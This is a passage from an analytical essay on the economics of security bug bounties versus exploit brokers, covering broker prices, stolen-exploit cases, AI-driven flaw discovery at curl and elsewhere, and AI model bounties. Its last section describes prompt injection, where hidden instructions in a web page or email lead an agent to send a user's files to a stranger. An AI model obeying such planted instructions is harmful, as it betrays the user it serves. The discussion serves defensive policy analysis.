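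To compare the offers, let *a* be the chance that the programme pays, *B* the bounty, *C* the cost of the remaining work and *P* the broker's advertised price. Reporting pays better on average if the finder expects to collect less than this share of *P*:

(*a* × *B* + *C*) / *P*

Suppose that bounty programmes pay four times out of five and the remaining work costs $300,000 (both figures are invented). At the midpoints of Crowdfense's price ranges, a finder would expect to earn more from a bounty if they expected to collect less than 32% of Crowdfense's price for an iPhone chain that needs no action by the user, 37% for one that goes through Safari, 33% for Chrome and 18% for Android. Reputation, legal risk and conscience are further reasons to report the flaw.

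An established seller whom the broker trusts can probably expect more than a third, but a newcomer may not, because they can't tell whether the broker has a customer waiting or will find a reason to refuse the exploit.

Apple doubles the reward for a chain that defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that protects people whom spyware companies are likely to target. Such a chain could earn $4 million, which raises the break-even share to 58%. Apple adds another 50% of the basic reward if the flaws are in new features of a test version, bringing the total to $5 million. Brokers have less use for those flaws because few of their customers' targets run test versions.

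The reward is worth less to finders who doubt they will get it. Apple pays only for the first complete report of a flaw. The security researchers known as Mysk reported a flaw in Apple's Mac software in October 2025. Apple fixed it the following March, then told them their report was a duplicate and paid nothing. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) quotes their reply that they would no longer report flaws through the programme, along with similar complaints from other finders. Apple may have been right about the duplicate, but outsiders can't check. If such stories lower a finder's estimate of the chance of payment from 80% to 50%, the effect is the same as cutting the $2 million reward to $1.25 million. Target Flags don't solve this problem, because they show only that an exploit works and can't establish who found the flaw first.

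### Rewards for part of a chain

Finders who have only one part of an exploit chain are paid much less. Apple pays up to $1 million for a browser attack that reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system. It pays up to $300,000 for one that only escapes the browser's confinement, and $10,000 for one that only runs code inside the browser.

Casey Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, only the expected payoff from what somebody can do with it. Apple pays $10,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the browser, reasoning that this does little harm on its own because the browser is isolated from the rest of the phone. But a spyware company that already has the other flaws in an attack chain may be willing to pay a great deal for it. Fixing any one of these flaws breaks the chain, so the repair can be worth far more than $10,000.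 Paying more for every browser flaw would be expensive, but Apple could add a bonus for flaws that resemble those it has seen in real attacks.

Google has also shifted money towards complete exploit chains. It cut rewards for simple Android and Chrome flaws when it raised its top reward, according to Android Authority. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that Google restored some of the Chrome reward money in October.

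### Firewalls and routers

Defenders could beat brokers' prices more easily for network equipment. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco, Fortinet or SonicWall device, and $50,000 for one against a D-Link or Netgear home router. TrendAI considers these exploits underpriced. Firewalls and remote-access devices sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and attackers have used a single exploit for such a device against hundreds of victims. At Pwn2Own in 2024, exploits for home routers earned between $3,000 and $25,000.

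A large maker of firewalls could easily offer more than $100,000 for a serious flaw. The buyer of last resort that Frei and Rochford proposed would have paid $250,000 for a critical flaw. Brokers could raise their prices in response, but that would hurt customers who chose these exploits because they were cheap.

Some state-backed hackers may well have budgets small enough for higher exploit prices to matter. In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published an analysis of files from one attacker's computer. The analysis attributed the files to a North Korean group, though TrendAI thinks the attacker was more likely working for China. TrendAI inferred from the mix of custom and freely available tools that the attacker had limited resources and treated firewall exploits as expendable. An extra $200,000 for each exploit would matter more to such an attacker than to a major intelligence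 agency.

### Exploits stolen from a government supplier

The case of Peter Williams is a rare example of a broker's agreed prices becoming public. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining the company that became Trenchant. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that he contacted the broker Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. His first contract was for about $240,000. Another, in December 2023, promised $2 million, the same amount the broker had advertised that September, so at least one of its advertised prices led to a signed contract.

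Operation Zero paid part of the contract price once it had confirmed that the code worked, and owed the rest only if the code kept working. Under the last contract, in June 2025, Williams was to receive $300,000 followed by two payments of $100,000. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and court documents confirm upfront payments of just over $1.3 million.

That is about a third of the total, close to the share below which a finder with an iPhone exploit chain should prefer Apple's reward. But Williams may have received more than the documents show, and the FBI confronted him in August 2025, before the last payment was due. Freelancers selling their own work would probably collect a larger share.

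Trenchant kept its exploits on a network not connected to the internet. Williams copied them onto a portable drive, moved them to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling one of its components. It put Williams, who had just become general manager, in charge of the person investigating the leak. He made his last sale days before a meeting with the FBI about the theft.

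On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for selling eight exploit components, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the theft had cost his employer $35 million. The US sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, the same day. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* reports that the broker marketed its exploits to customers outside NATO, never told software makers about the flaws and resold some of the stolen tools.

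The sanctions also covered two companies with offices in Dubai that US officials linked to Zelenyuk. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) lists their founding dates as December 2024 and 2025, so the trade had begun to spread to other countries before the US acted, which makes it harder to stop with sanctions.

No bounty was competing for the exploits Williams sold, which were already in a private stockpile before he began selling them. Trenchant's employees had the job of supplying exploits to the US government and its allies. These were the company's only customers, and they wanted the underlying flaws to stay open.

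A bounty would not have suited Williams either, even though some programmes offered more than the $240,000 he accepted for the first exploit. A programme would normally have needed his real name to pay him, and a sudden fix might have alerted Trenchant to the leak. Operation Zero accepted a false name, paid in cryptocurrency and had its own reasons to keep the flaw secret.

Outsiders could still have made the stolen exploits worthless by finding and reporting the same flaws. The government could have done so faster by telling the software makers about the flaws as soon as it learned what the broker had. An agency might reasonably keep a flaw secret while it thinks nobody else knows about it, but that reasoning no longer applies once a Russian broker is selling an exploit for it.

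### Coruna and the second-hand market

Exploits can also pass from one user to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the Coruna iPhone exploit kit through three groups in 2025. In February, Google captured parts of the kit as a surveillance company's customer used it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked visitors regardless of location and stole from their cryptocurrency wallets.

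The kit held 23 exploits that formed five complete chains. Google could not determine how the kit had spread, but thought the pattern suggested an active market in second-hand exploits.

Five of the exploits gave the attacker a way in through the browser, and together they covered every version of the iPhone's software from September 2019 to December 2023:

| Exploit's code name | Versions it attacked | Version that fixed the flaw |
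|---|---|---|
| buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2 |
| jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6 |
| bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2 |
| terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6 |
| cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 17.3 |

Each time a fix blocked one exploit, another worked on the versions that followed. This suggests that losing exploits to fixes may do little harm to a developer with many others. But the developer may have written some of the exploits later to attack people with old phones, so the list does not prove that the kit always worked against the newest version.

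Apple had already fixed every flaw in the Coruna kit when Google saw the three groups using it, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). None of the groups was using a zero-day. Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, thirteen months before Google first saw Coruna exploit it. A larger bounty in 2025 would not have protected these victims, but installing an update would have. Lockdown Mode would also have protected them, because the kit shut down when it detected that setting.

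Because many people are slow to install fixes, an exploit can keep doing harm long after its first owner has finished with it. Reporting a flaw instead of selling it therefore prevents more harm than it appears to, because it keeps the exploit from every later owner as well as the first buyer.

Some people have linked Coruna to Trenchant, though others dispute the connection. The timing would allow it, since Williams was selling stolen exploits between 2022 and 2025. Google did not name a developer. It noted that the code's comments were in native English, but that would fit companies in several countries. Whoever wrote it, a sophisticated kit escaped its first user's control.

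### Flaws that a state obtains by law

A 2021 Chinese rule requires zero-days to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The state therefore learns of each reported flaw without having to buy it, while users are still exposed.

In Atefi and colleagues' browser data, fixes took an average of 81 days to reach Chromium's public versions. If the ministry heard of a flaw two days after the maker, it would know about the flaw for about eleven weeks before users could install the fix. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. A Chinese agency working at that speed would have about eight weeks to use the exploit before the fix was released.

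The evidence that Chinese agencies use mandatory vulnerability reports for attacks is circumstantial. The penalty for Alibaba's cloud company over Log4Shell shows that the authorities care about learning of flaws early, and Benincasa found ties between the employers of leading bounty hunters and Chinese intelligence. Neither fact links a particular mandatory report to a particular attack. To show that link, researchers would need the dates of many reports and of the first attacks that used the same flaws.

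China has also had buyers that operated openly. One, the Nvwa Project, published detailed prices and was still seeking flaws in 2020. TrendAI says regulatory changes have since hidden most such programmes from public view. The Chinese state, which receives flaws by law, may still want to buy finished exploits, but outsiders can no longer see what it offers for them.

Raising a bounty does little to reduce this kind of supply, and may increase it if the finder or the maker has to report the flaw to the ministry. Faster repairs would help more. If makers got fixes to users within 24 days of a report, half of the exploits would not be ready before the fix arrived, assuming the ministry's two-day delay and the same development times.

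### What criminals buy

Criminals advertise a very different set of exploits from the ones brokers want. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of adverts for exploits on underground forums between January and October 2026. Microsoft's products accounted for 32% of the adverts, and WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, for 15%. Nearly all the WordPress exploits were for add-ons by other developers. Fortinet's network equipment and Linux had 7% each, while Apple's Mac software had only 2%.

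Some deals closed in less than six hours, which suggests that buyers are ready to pay. But BI.ZONE counted what sellers offered and gave no independent confirmation that the exploits worked. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the adverts that the exploit worked on current versions of the software. One seller offered to take over Google accounts after a single click, a claim that needs checking.

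As a Russian firm, BI.ZONE is well placed to watch Russian-language forums, though it also sells protection against the threats it describes. ZeroFox provides a little outside support for its findings. BI.ZONE lists the email server Kerio Connect among the targets, and ZeroFox saw a seller advertise a zero-day for that product in February 2026.

The asking prices are much lower than brokers' offers for phone exploits. *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), from Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, lists a zero-day for Joomla, a popular website system, at $80,000. In the company's *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026), a seller wanted $11,000 for a flaw said to affect about 1,000 systems, or about $11 per system.

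A legal buyer could afford to beat these prices. Frei and Rochford's proposed programme would have paid $150,000 for a high-severity flaw, almost twice the price of the Joomla exploit. Many of the products are also the kind it was meant to cover, since the developer of a free website add-on can rarely pay a large bounty. Some sellers would still prefer the forum because they want to stay anonymous or plan to sell the same exploit several times.

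Buying up these exploits would stop only some crime, because most attacks use flaws that are already public, as Ablon and Bogart noted, and some thieves steal passwords or keys instead. The group in China that used Coruna exploited old flaws and had to lure people to its fake websites before the kit could work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a gang uses purchased zero-days in 5% of its break-ins. A bounty that took all those flaws off the market would prevent at most 5% of the gang's attacks, and fewer if the gang switched to stolen passwords. The share will be higher for gangs that specialise in new flaws in business software, and they can do a great deal of damage with one exploit. Even so, it makes sense for most organisations to install updates and protect their passwords before worrying about who is buying zero-days.

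### Which buyers a bounty can affect

A bounty has the best chance against buyers who depend on independent finders and can't easily raise their prices. These include criminals who shop on forums and state-backed teams that rely on cheap firewall exploits. A legal offer of a few hundred thousand dollars could draw away some of their suppliers and lead the rest to charge more.

A broker with rich clients can respond more easily. If *k* customers will each pay *w* for the same exploit, the broker can offer the finder anything up to

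*k* × *w*

minus its own costs. Five governments paying $2 million each would support an offer of nearly $10 million. Apple could match that and buy five chains a year for $50 million, which is a small sum for a company of its size. The governments could then pay more, and the bidding might continue until it reached what the access was worth to them. Those with small budgets would drop out first, while the richest kept buying.

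Software makers have enough money to compete with brokers. Google has paid more than $81 million in bounties since 2010, according to TechRadar, while the broker Crowdfense has announced a budget of $30 million. But Google spreads its money over many ordinary flaws, and a broker can spend most of its budget on a few exploit chains. To compete, a maker has to reserve money for these chains and pay promptly when one arrives.

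Price matters much less to agencies and contractors that employ their own finders. A generous bounty might persuade an expert to stay independent instead of joining a company like Trenchant, but it won't persuade the company to report the flaws it already holds. A bounty can work against these attackers only by paying outsiders to find and report the same flaws, so that the maker can fix them. Against a state that collects flaws by law, even that helps only if the maker can get the fix to users before the state finishes its exploit.

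## What cheap discovery by AI does to the argument

The arguments over bounties date from a time when few people could find serious flaws. Geer wanted to overpay them, Moussouris feared that high prices would lure them away from software companies, and brokers charged for months of their labour. By 2026 AI models could do much of the searching, sometimes for a few dollars. The cost of checking and repairing flaws has not fallen as fast, so a programme that pays mainly for discovery may be buying what the software's maker needs least.

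### What it costs to find a flaw

In August 2026, XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built a Chrome exploit chain by directing AI agents that ran a publicly available OpenAI model. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for it. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) wrote in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that before such models, a chain like this took a four-person team six to nine months. This one took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

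The six days followed months of preparation. XBOW set its staff the challenge in January, and their first complete chain took two months. People also chose the targets, questioned what the agents found and decided which flaws to combine. Still, if a month of an expert's time costs $20,000 (an invented figure), the old method would have cost $480,000 to $720,000, far more than Google's reward. The six-day version would leave a profit of about $200,000, before subtracting the cost of preparation.

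XBOW sells AI security testing, and two other firms in that business have published cheaper results. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* describes an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome, built from flaws that were already public. It cost $2,283 and took about twenty hours of human help. In Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, seven generally available models searched for one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best model of eight months earlier had not found it after 25 hours and $350, while a newer one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

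Xint already knew the flaw was there, but someone searching blindly also pays for the runs that find nothing. If one run in a thousand succeeds, finding a flaw at the headline figure of $4.24 a run costs an average of $4,240, which is still cheap compared with a broker's price.

Google, which also sells AI models, has broader data. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI could let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this difference largely reflects which systems people choose to examine with AI, since many research teams use it to audit sensitive ones. Public records have no standard way to credit AI, so nobody knows what share of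 the increase it accounts for.

### How curl stopped paying and got more reports

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE (2026), another company that sells AI security analysis. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. Over the years curl's bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or a little over $1,100 each.

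More than 15% of the reports sent to curl used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people submitted flaws that AI models had made up. Slides from Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one report in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the reported crash did not happen. Other people used AI carefully, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But the team was exhausting itself separating the good reports from the bad ones, and it stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

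The team also left the HackerOne platform, found the alternative worse, and returned in March without restoring the money, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*. By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Because the share confirmed had also at least tripled, the project was receiving at least six times as many reports of real flaws. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day and said the project had never been under such pressure.

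In July the team refused all vulnerability reports so its members could recover. Maintainers returned to the features they had neglected, and Stenberg knew of no resulting harm, though he admitted it was too early to be sure. The October release fixed 22 flaws. One was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and Stenberg (2026) said in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team had brought the release forward because of it. Later that month the team was receiving about ten new reports a day (Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026).

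Since 26 October, curl has asked people who find flaws of low or medium severity to post them in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that attackers can also read the posts and so have slightly longer to exploit each flaw, and said he saw no way to avoid this.

Curl clearly did not need to pay to keep receiving reports. It is harder to say that ending payment improved them, because the models were getting better in the same months. The finders also had other rewards. AISLE advertises that it found six of the 18 flaws in curl's June release, more than twice as many as its nearest AI rival. Such publicity is probably worth more to a company than a few thousand dollars. A little-known library doesn't offer that publicity, so its maintainers might wait a long time for anyone to search it for flaws unpaid.

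curl's experience also says little about diversion. Everyone in its figures chose to report. Somebody who found a high-severity flaw in software on billions of devices could have taken it to a broker, and a $1,100 bounty would hardly have stopped them.

### Invalid reports and too many valid ones

AI creates two problems for bounty programmes, and they call for different remedies. Some programmes receive many reports of flaws that don't exist, while others receive more reports of real flaws than their staff can handle.

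curl has moved from the first problem to the second. Invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, Stenberg (2026) wrote that October in *ignore the slop*, although every one of the several hundred recent reports had involved AI. Yet that same month Google suspended most rewards for flaws in its own open-source software until 2027, saying that the vast majority of the automated reports it received were invalid. The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. The file-sharing project Nextcloud also stopped paying because of invalid reports. It still credits finders, but heise online's *Due to AI* says it now ignores any report that its sender has not checked by hand.

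The money may explain why Google still had the problem and curl did not. Someone who submits unchecked reports comes out ahead on average when

*a* × *B* > *c*

where *a* is the chance that the programme pays, *B* is the bounty and *c* is the cost of producing the report. If a report costs $4, even the $100 minimum makes it worth trying with a 4% chance of success, and a $1,000 reward makes 0.4% enough. Without a reward, the guess earns nothing. This can't be the whole story, since Google and curl cover different software and may judge validity differently. But it suggests that a cash reward combined with nearly free reports will attract guesses, whatever the quality of the best models.

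A maker can discourage speculative reports by demanding proof. When Google redesigned its bounties in spring 2026, it asked for short reports containing little more than a way to reproduce the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. AI also makes such proofs easier for honest finders to produce. Stenberg says that producing one used to be a hard part of the job and now takes "a prompt or two".

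Better proof does less about a flood of real flaws. Suppose a team has *H* hours a month for security reports. It needs *t* hours to check each report and *w* hours to repair each real flaw, and a share *v* of the reports are real. The most flaws it can fix in a month is

*H* / (*t*/*v* + *w*)

With 160 hours a month and four hours for each repair (again, all invented), the results are:

| Share of reports that are real | Hours to check one report | Flaws fixed in a month |
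|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 2 | 9.2 |
| 15% | 1 | 15 |
| 100% | 2 | 27 |

Filtering out invalid reports helps a lot at first, because when only 5% of reports are valid, the team spends ten hours checking for every hour it spends repairing. But even with a perfect filter, the team can fix only 27 flaws a month. If finders send it 60, a larger bounty will add to the backlog without getting more flaws fixed. The formula ignores severity, so it understates how well a team does if it fixes the worst flaws first.

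The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund for widely used open-source software, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026 for the second reason. HackerOne (2026) explained in the programme's policy that AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them. The fund had given 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, and had paid only after the project fixed the flaw and published a notice. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. At an 80–20 split, the projects' share would have been about $300,000 over fourteen years.

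Projects that relied on the fund had to stop paying too. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, had offered rewards through the fund since 2016 and suspended them when the money ended, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Companies are falling behind as well. HackerOne, which sells help with sorting reports, says submissions on its platform have risen by 76% while the number of unresolved critical flaws has grown 25-fold.

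### Paying people to check and fix

If repair is now the bottleneck, defenders should spend their next dollar on it. Google's Patch Rewards Program does this by paying people for security improvements to open-source projects, and Google pointed finders to it when it suspended its open-source bounty. Google has also started offering rewards to outsiders who add new kinds of checks to OSV-SCALIBR, its tool for finding vulnerable components in other software, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is close to what Moussouris was asking for in 2015.

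Paying for patches works best when writing them is the slow part, but at curl the slow part is usually assessing reports. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Maintainers also have to check patches from outsiders. Proposed changes written with AI have risen steeply at curl, some from people who did not seem to understand them, and the project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time. A generous reward for patches could therefore leave maintainers with a queue of patches to review as well as a queue of reports.

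A project like curl is short of attention from the few people who know its code well. Money can buy more of it by letting volunteers work full time or, more slowly, by training newcomers. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have put $12.5 million towards AI tools that help open-source maintainers sort reports, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. Tools can cut the checking time in the formula above, but someone still has to decide whether a strange behaviour endangers anyone.

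Users won't necessarily pay for repairs themselves. When curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July, Stenberg promised to keep supporting paying customers. That gave worried companies a reason to become customers, but none did. Each company can wait for another to fund the repairs and then install them for free, so Frei and Rochford's argument for collectively funding discovery now applies at least as well to maintenance.

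Moving all the money away from discovery is risky, however, because defenders would then rely on companies that scan famous projects for publicity, and attackers have good reason to search the neglected ones. It seems better to stop paying for common, minor flaws, which are reported anyway, and keep rewards for serious flaws and for software that nobody is searching.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

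Another proposal is to let defenders search for flaws before attackers can. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to the general public, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation.

The idea is sound if the head start lasts long enough for defenders to find a flaw, check it, write a fix and get people to install it before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, about two months later, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In Atefi and colleagues' data, fixes took an average of 81 days to reach Chromium's public versions. At that pace, many flaws found on the first day of the head start would still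 have been open when it ended. The safeguards may have extended the head start, and companies that expected a rush could have worked faster than usual.

Outside evidence on what Mythos added is mixed. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In May, Stenberg announced that Mythos had found one confirmed flaw in curl. Other researchers then ran their own tools on curl, and the June release fixed a record 18 flaws. This account comes from AISLE, which sells one of those tools and benefits from the comparison. Even so, one search with a very strong model evidently left many flaws for others to find.

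Later results from Anthropic make a better case for letting defenders go first. The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) that the model built five working exploit chains against major platforms in laboratory tests, and that the makers had patched the flaws Anthropic reported by the time the news came out. Nobody had to outbid a broker for the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October, because Anthropic found it, as Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026 mentions.

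That discovery persuaded curl to join OSS Scanner, through which Anthropic searches important open-source projects free of charge. On 5 November a single email brought 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how the maintainers judged them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
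| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one recommended a change that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but for most of the problems a person had to analyse a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if it kept producing such trivial findings. A free scan saves a project from paying a bounty, but the project still has to do nearly all the work that follows.

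### The PHP flaws and the race to install fixes

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Supporters of bounties would see this as a good start, since the researchers reported the flaws and the developers fixed them.

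But word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would work out the flaws before website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK had heard of no mass exploitation. The defenders seem to have done well in those first days, but it is rare for a flaw to be in such famous software, get worldwide publicity and have website owners willing to interrupt their own services.

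Earlier in the year, an AI research agent run by Hacktron found a serious flaw in the products of BeyondTrust, which makes remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more within a week.

How quickly attackers can build an exploit matters because customers install fixes gradually. If half of those still exposed install the fix each month, an attacker who takes 22 days to build an exploit can use it against about 60% of systems, while one who takes four days can use it against 91%. AI therefore makes publishing a fix riskier for people who are slow to install it. But it also makes criminals more likely to find the flaw without the fix, so withholding fixes isn't a solution. The better response is to get fixes installed sooner, using automatic updates except where a failed update could halt operations, as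 in a factory.

Models can already do much of what criminals would need. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports a test on 41 already patched flaws. Mythos, with occasional hints from people, reached the highest level of success on 21 of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two.

Google's figures on real attacks are consistent with this. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. The other exploited flaws, which were already public, rose much faster, from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and announcements. Attackers still exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and a maker that could predict which ones would save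 its staff a lot of work.

### Whether AI shortens the life of attackers' stocks

Cheap discovery could make depletion work far better than it used to, because people who run the same models on the same code tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg receives duplicate reports that match in more detail than independent human reports ever did. XBOW's prize-winning chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of its flaws, and the team had to swap in a spare. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by Calif, a security firm that built its own Chrome chain with AI, says that flaws found by language models are increasingly likely to be known to others.

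If AI raised the yearly chance of losing a flaw from about 20%, near the top of the older estimates, to 50%, an attacker with 20 flaws would lose about ten in the first year. A chain of three flaws with no spares would have an 87.5% chance of breaking within a year, up from 49%.

Nobody has measured such a rate, and duplicates among people who report flaws may not reveal much about a secret stockpile, because an agency can keep flaws it found by methods that the public models don't use. One hopeful sign is that curl's June release included the oldest flaw ever reported in the program. If AI can find flaws that people missed for so long, it may also find the old, well-hidden ones that an agency keeps.

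curl also offers some evidence on Geer's question of whether flaws are sparse. After months of intense searching by many teams, minor flaws were still turning up in large numbers, so those seem to be dense. High-severity ones remained very rare. A well-kept program may have few flaws that an attacker would really want, in which case finding and fixing them all is at least conceivable. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with earlier automatic testing, but he also points out that his team keeps adding flaws as it changes the code.

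Attackers can use the same tools to replace the flaws they lose. An attacker who finds three new flaws a year and loses 15% of the stock each year will end up holding about 20, by the same arithmetic as for a product's unfixed flaws. If AI triples both rates, the attacker still holds about 20, though each lasts a little over two years instead of nearly seven. Depletion then makes the attacker work harder to keep the same stock. It hurts most where replacement is still slow, as it probably is for complete phone chains, and where the attacker buys exploits and has to pay for each replacement.

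### Whether attackers still need sellers

Diversion works by taking suppliers away from attackers, so it doesn't work against an attacker who can find flaws with a subscription to an AI model and doesn't need a supplier.

In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). A criminal group had built the exploit to bypass two-factor login in a popular administration tool and planned to use it on a large scale. The group's mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw. As far as anyone knows, nobody sold the exploit to the group, so there was no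 seller for a bounty to win over.

This is one botched attempt, and criminals still advertise exploits to one another on forums. But costs are falling fastest for the ordinary flaws that such groups use. Xint argues that defenders should now worry about the median attacker with an off-the-shelf model and a credit card. Xint's business depends on that worry. But Stenberg, who has nothing to sell here, also wrote in April that it was probably a good time for "the bad guys", who could use the same tools before projects found time to fix their flaws.

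The future of the exploit trade is one of the most hotly debated subjects in the field, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), an essay for the New York security firm Margin Research. The essay describes a market somewhere between zero-days and flaws that are already public. The term "half-day" suits an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, but that the buyer can't count on being the only one to know.

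If AI makes flaws easier to discover, exploits for them should be worth less to a seller paid in instalments. If the monthly chance of discovery rises from one in five to one in two, the average value of a $100,000 sale on brokers' usual terms falls from $86,000 to $68,750. The finder also has less time to turn the flaw into a reliable tool before somebody reports it. Both changes favour reporting the flaw quickly, provided the bounty programme is still open and still pays. However, somebody else may also claim the bounty first.

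Some finders may decide that selling to either buyer isn't worth the trouble. Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, reported that one researcher published more than thirty demonstration exploits in summer 2026 without first telling the makers. Publishing a flaw destroys its value to brokers, but it also reveals the flaw to everyone else on the same day.

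The market for the hardest exploits has changed less. XBOW needed expert researchers and months of practice, and an exploit for spying must also be reliable and hard to notice. Crowdfense's list price for a Chrome chain was six times what Google paid XBOW. But a company that sells security testing gains a lot from announcing that it has broken into Chrome, and a broker would have required it to keep quiet. As more of the best finders are companies with AI products to promote, public credit may attract reports of flaws that the bounty alone could not.

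## Paying for flaws in AI models

AI companies run bounties for their own products, and some of the flaws they pay for differ from those in ordinary software. If a bug lets an intruder into a server, programmers can correct the faulty line of code. But a model learns from examples to refuse dangerous requests, so there is no faulty line to correct when it fails to refuse. The argument for bounties depends on reports leading to repairs, which is doubtful for some flaws in AI models.

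### Who can fix each kind of flaw

AI products contain ordinary software flaws. For example, a mistake in a chatbot's website might let one customer read another's conversations. The company's programmers can fix it, and a bounty works much as it would for any other website. Anthropic opened a public bounty on the HackerOne platform in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

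In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. A model acting as an agent may follow these instructions and send its user's files to a stranger. The model's maker can train it to ignore such instructions, and the company that builds the agent can require the user's approval for risky actions. Neither measure removes the cause, which is that models have trouble telling who is instructing them. Charles Ye, an independent researcher quoted in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, sees a real probability that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable".

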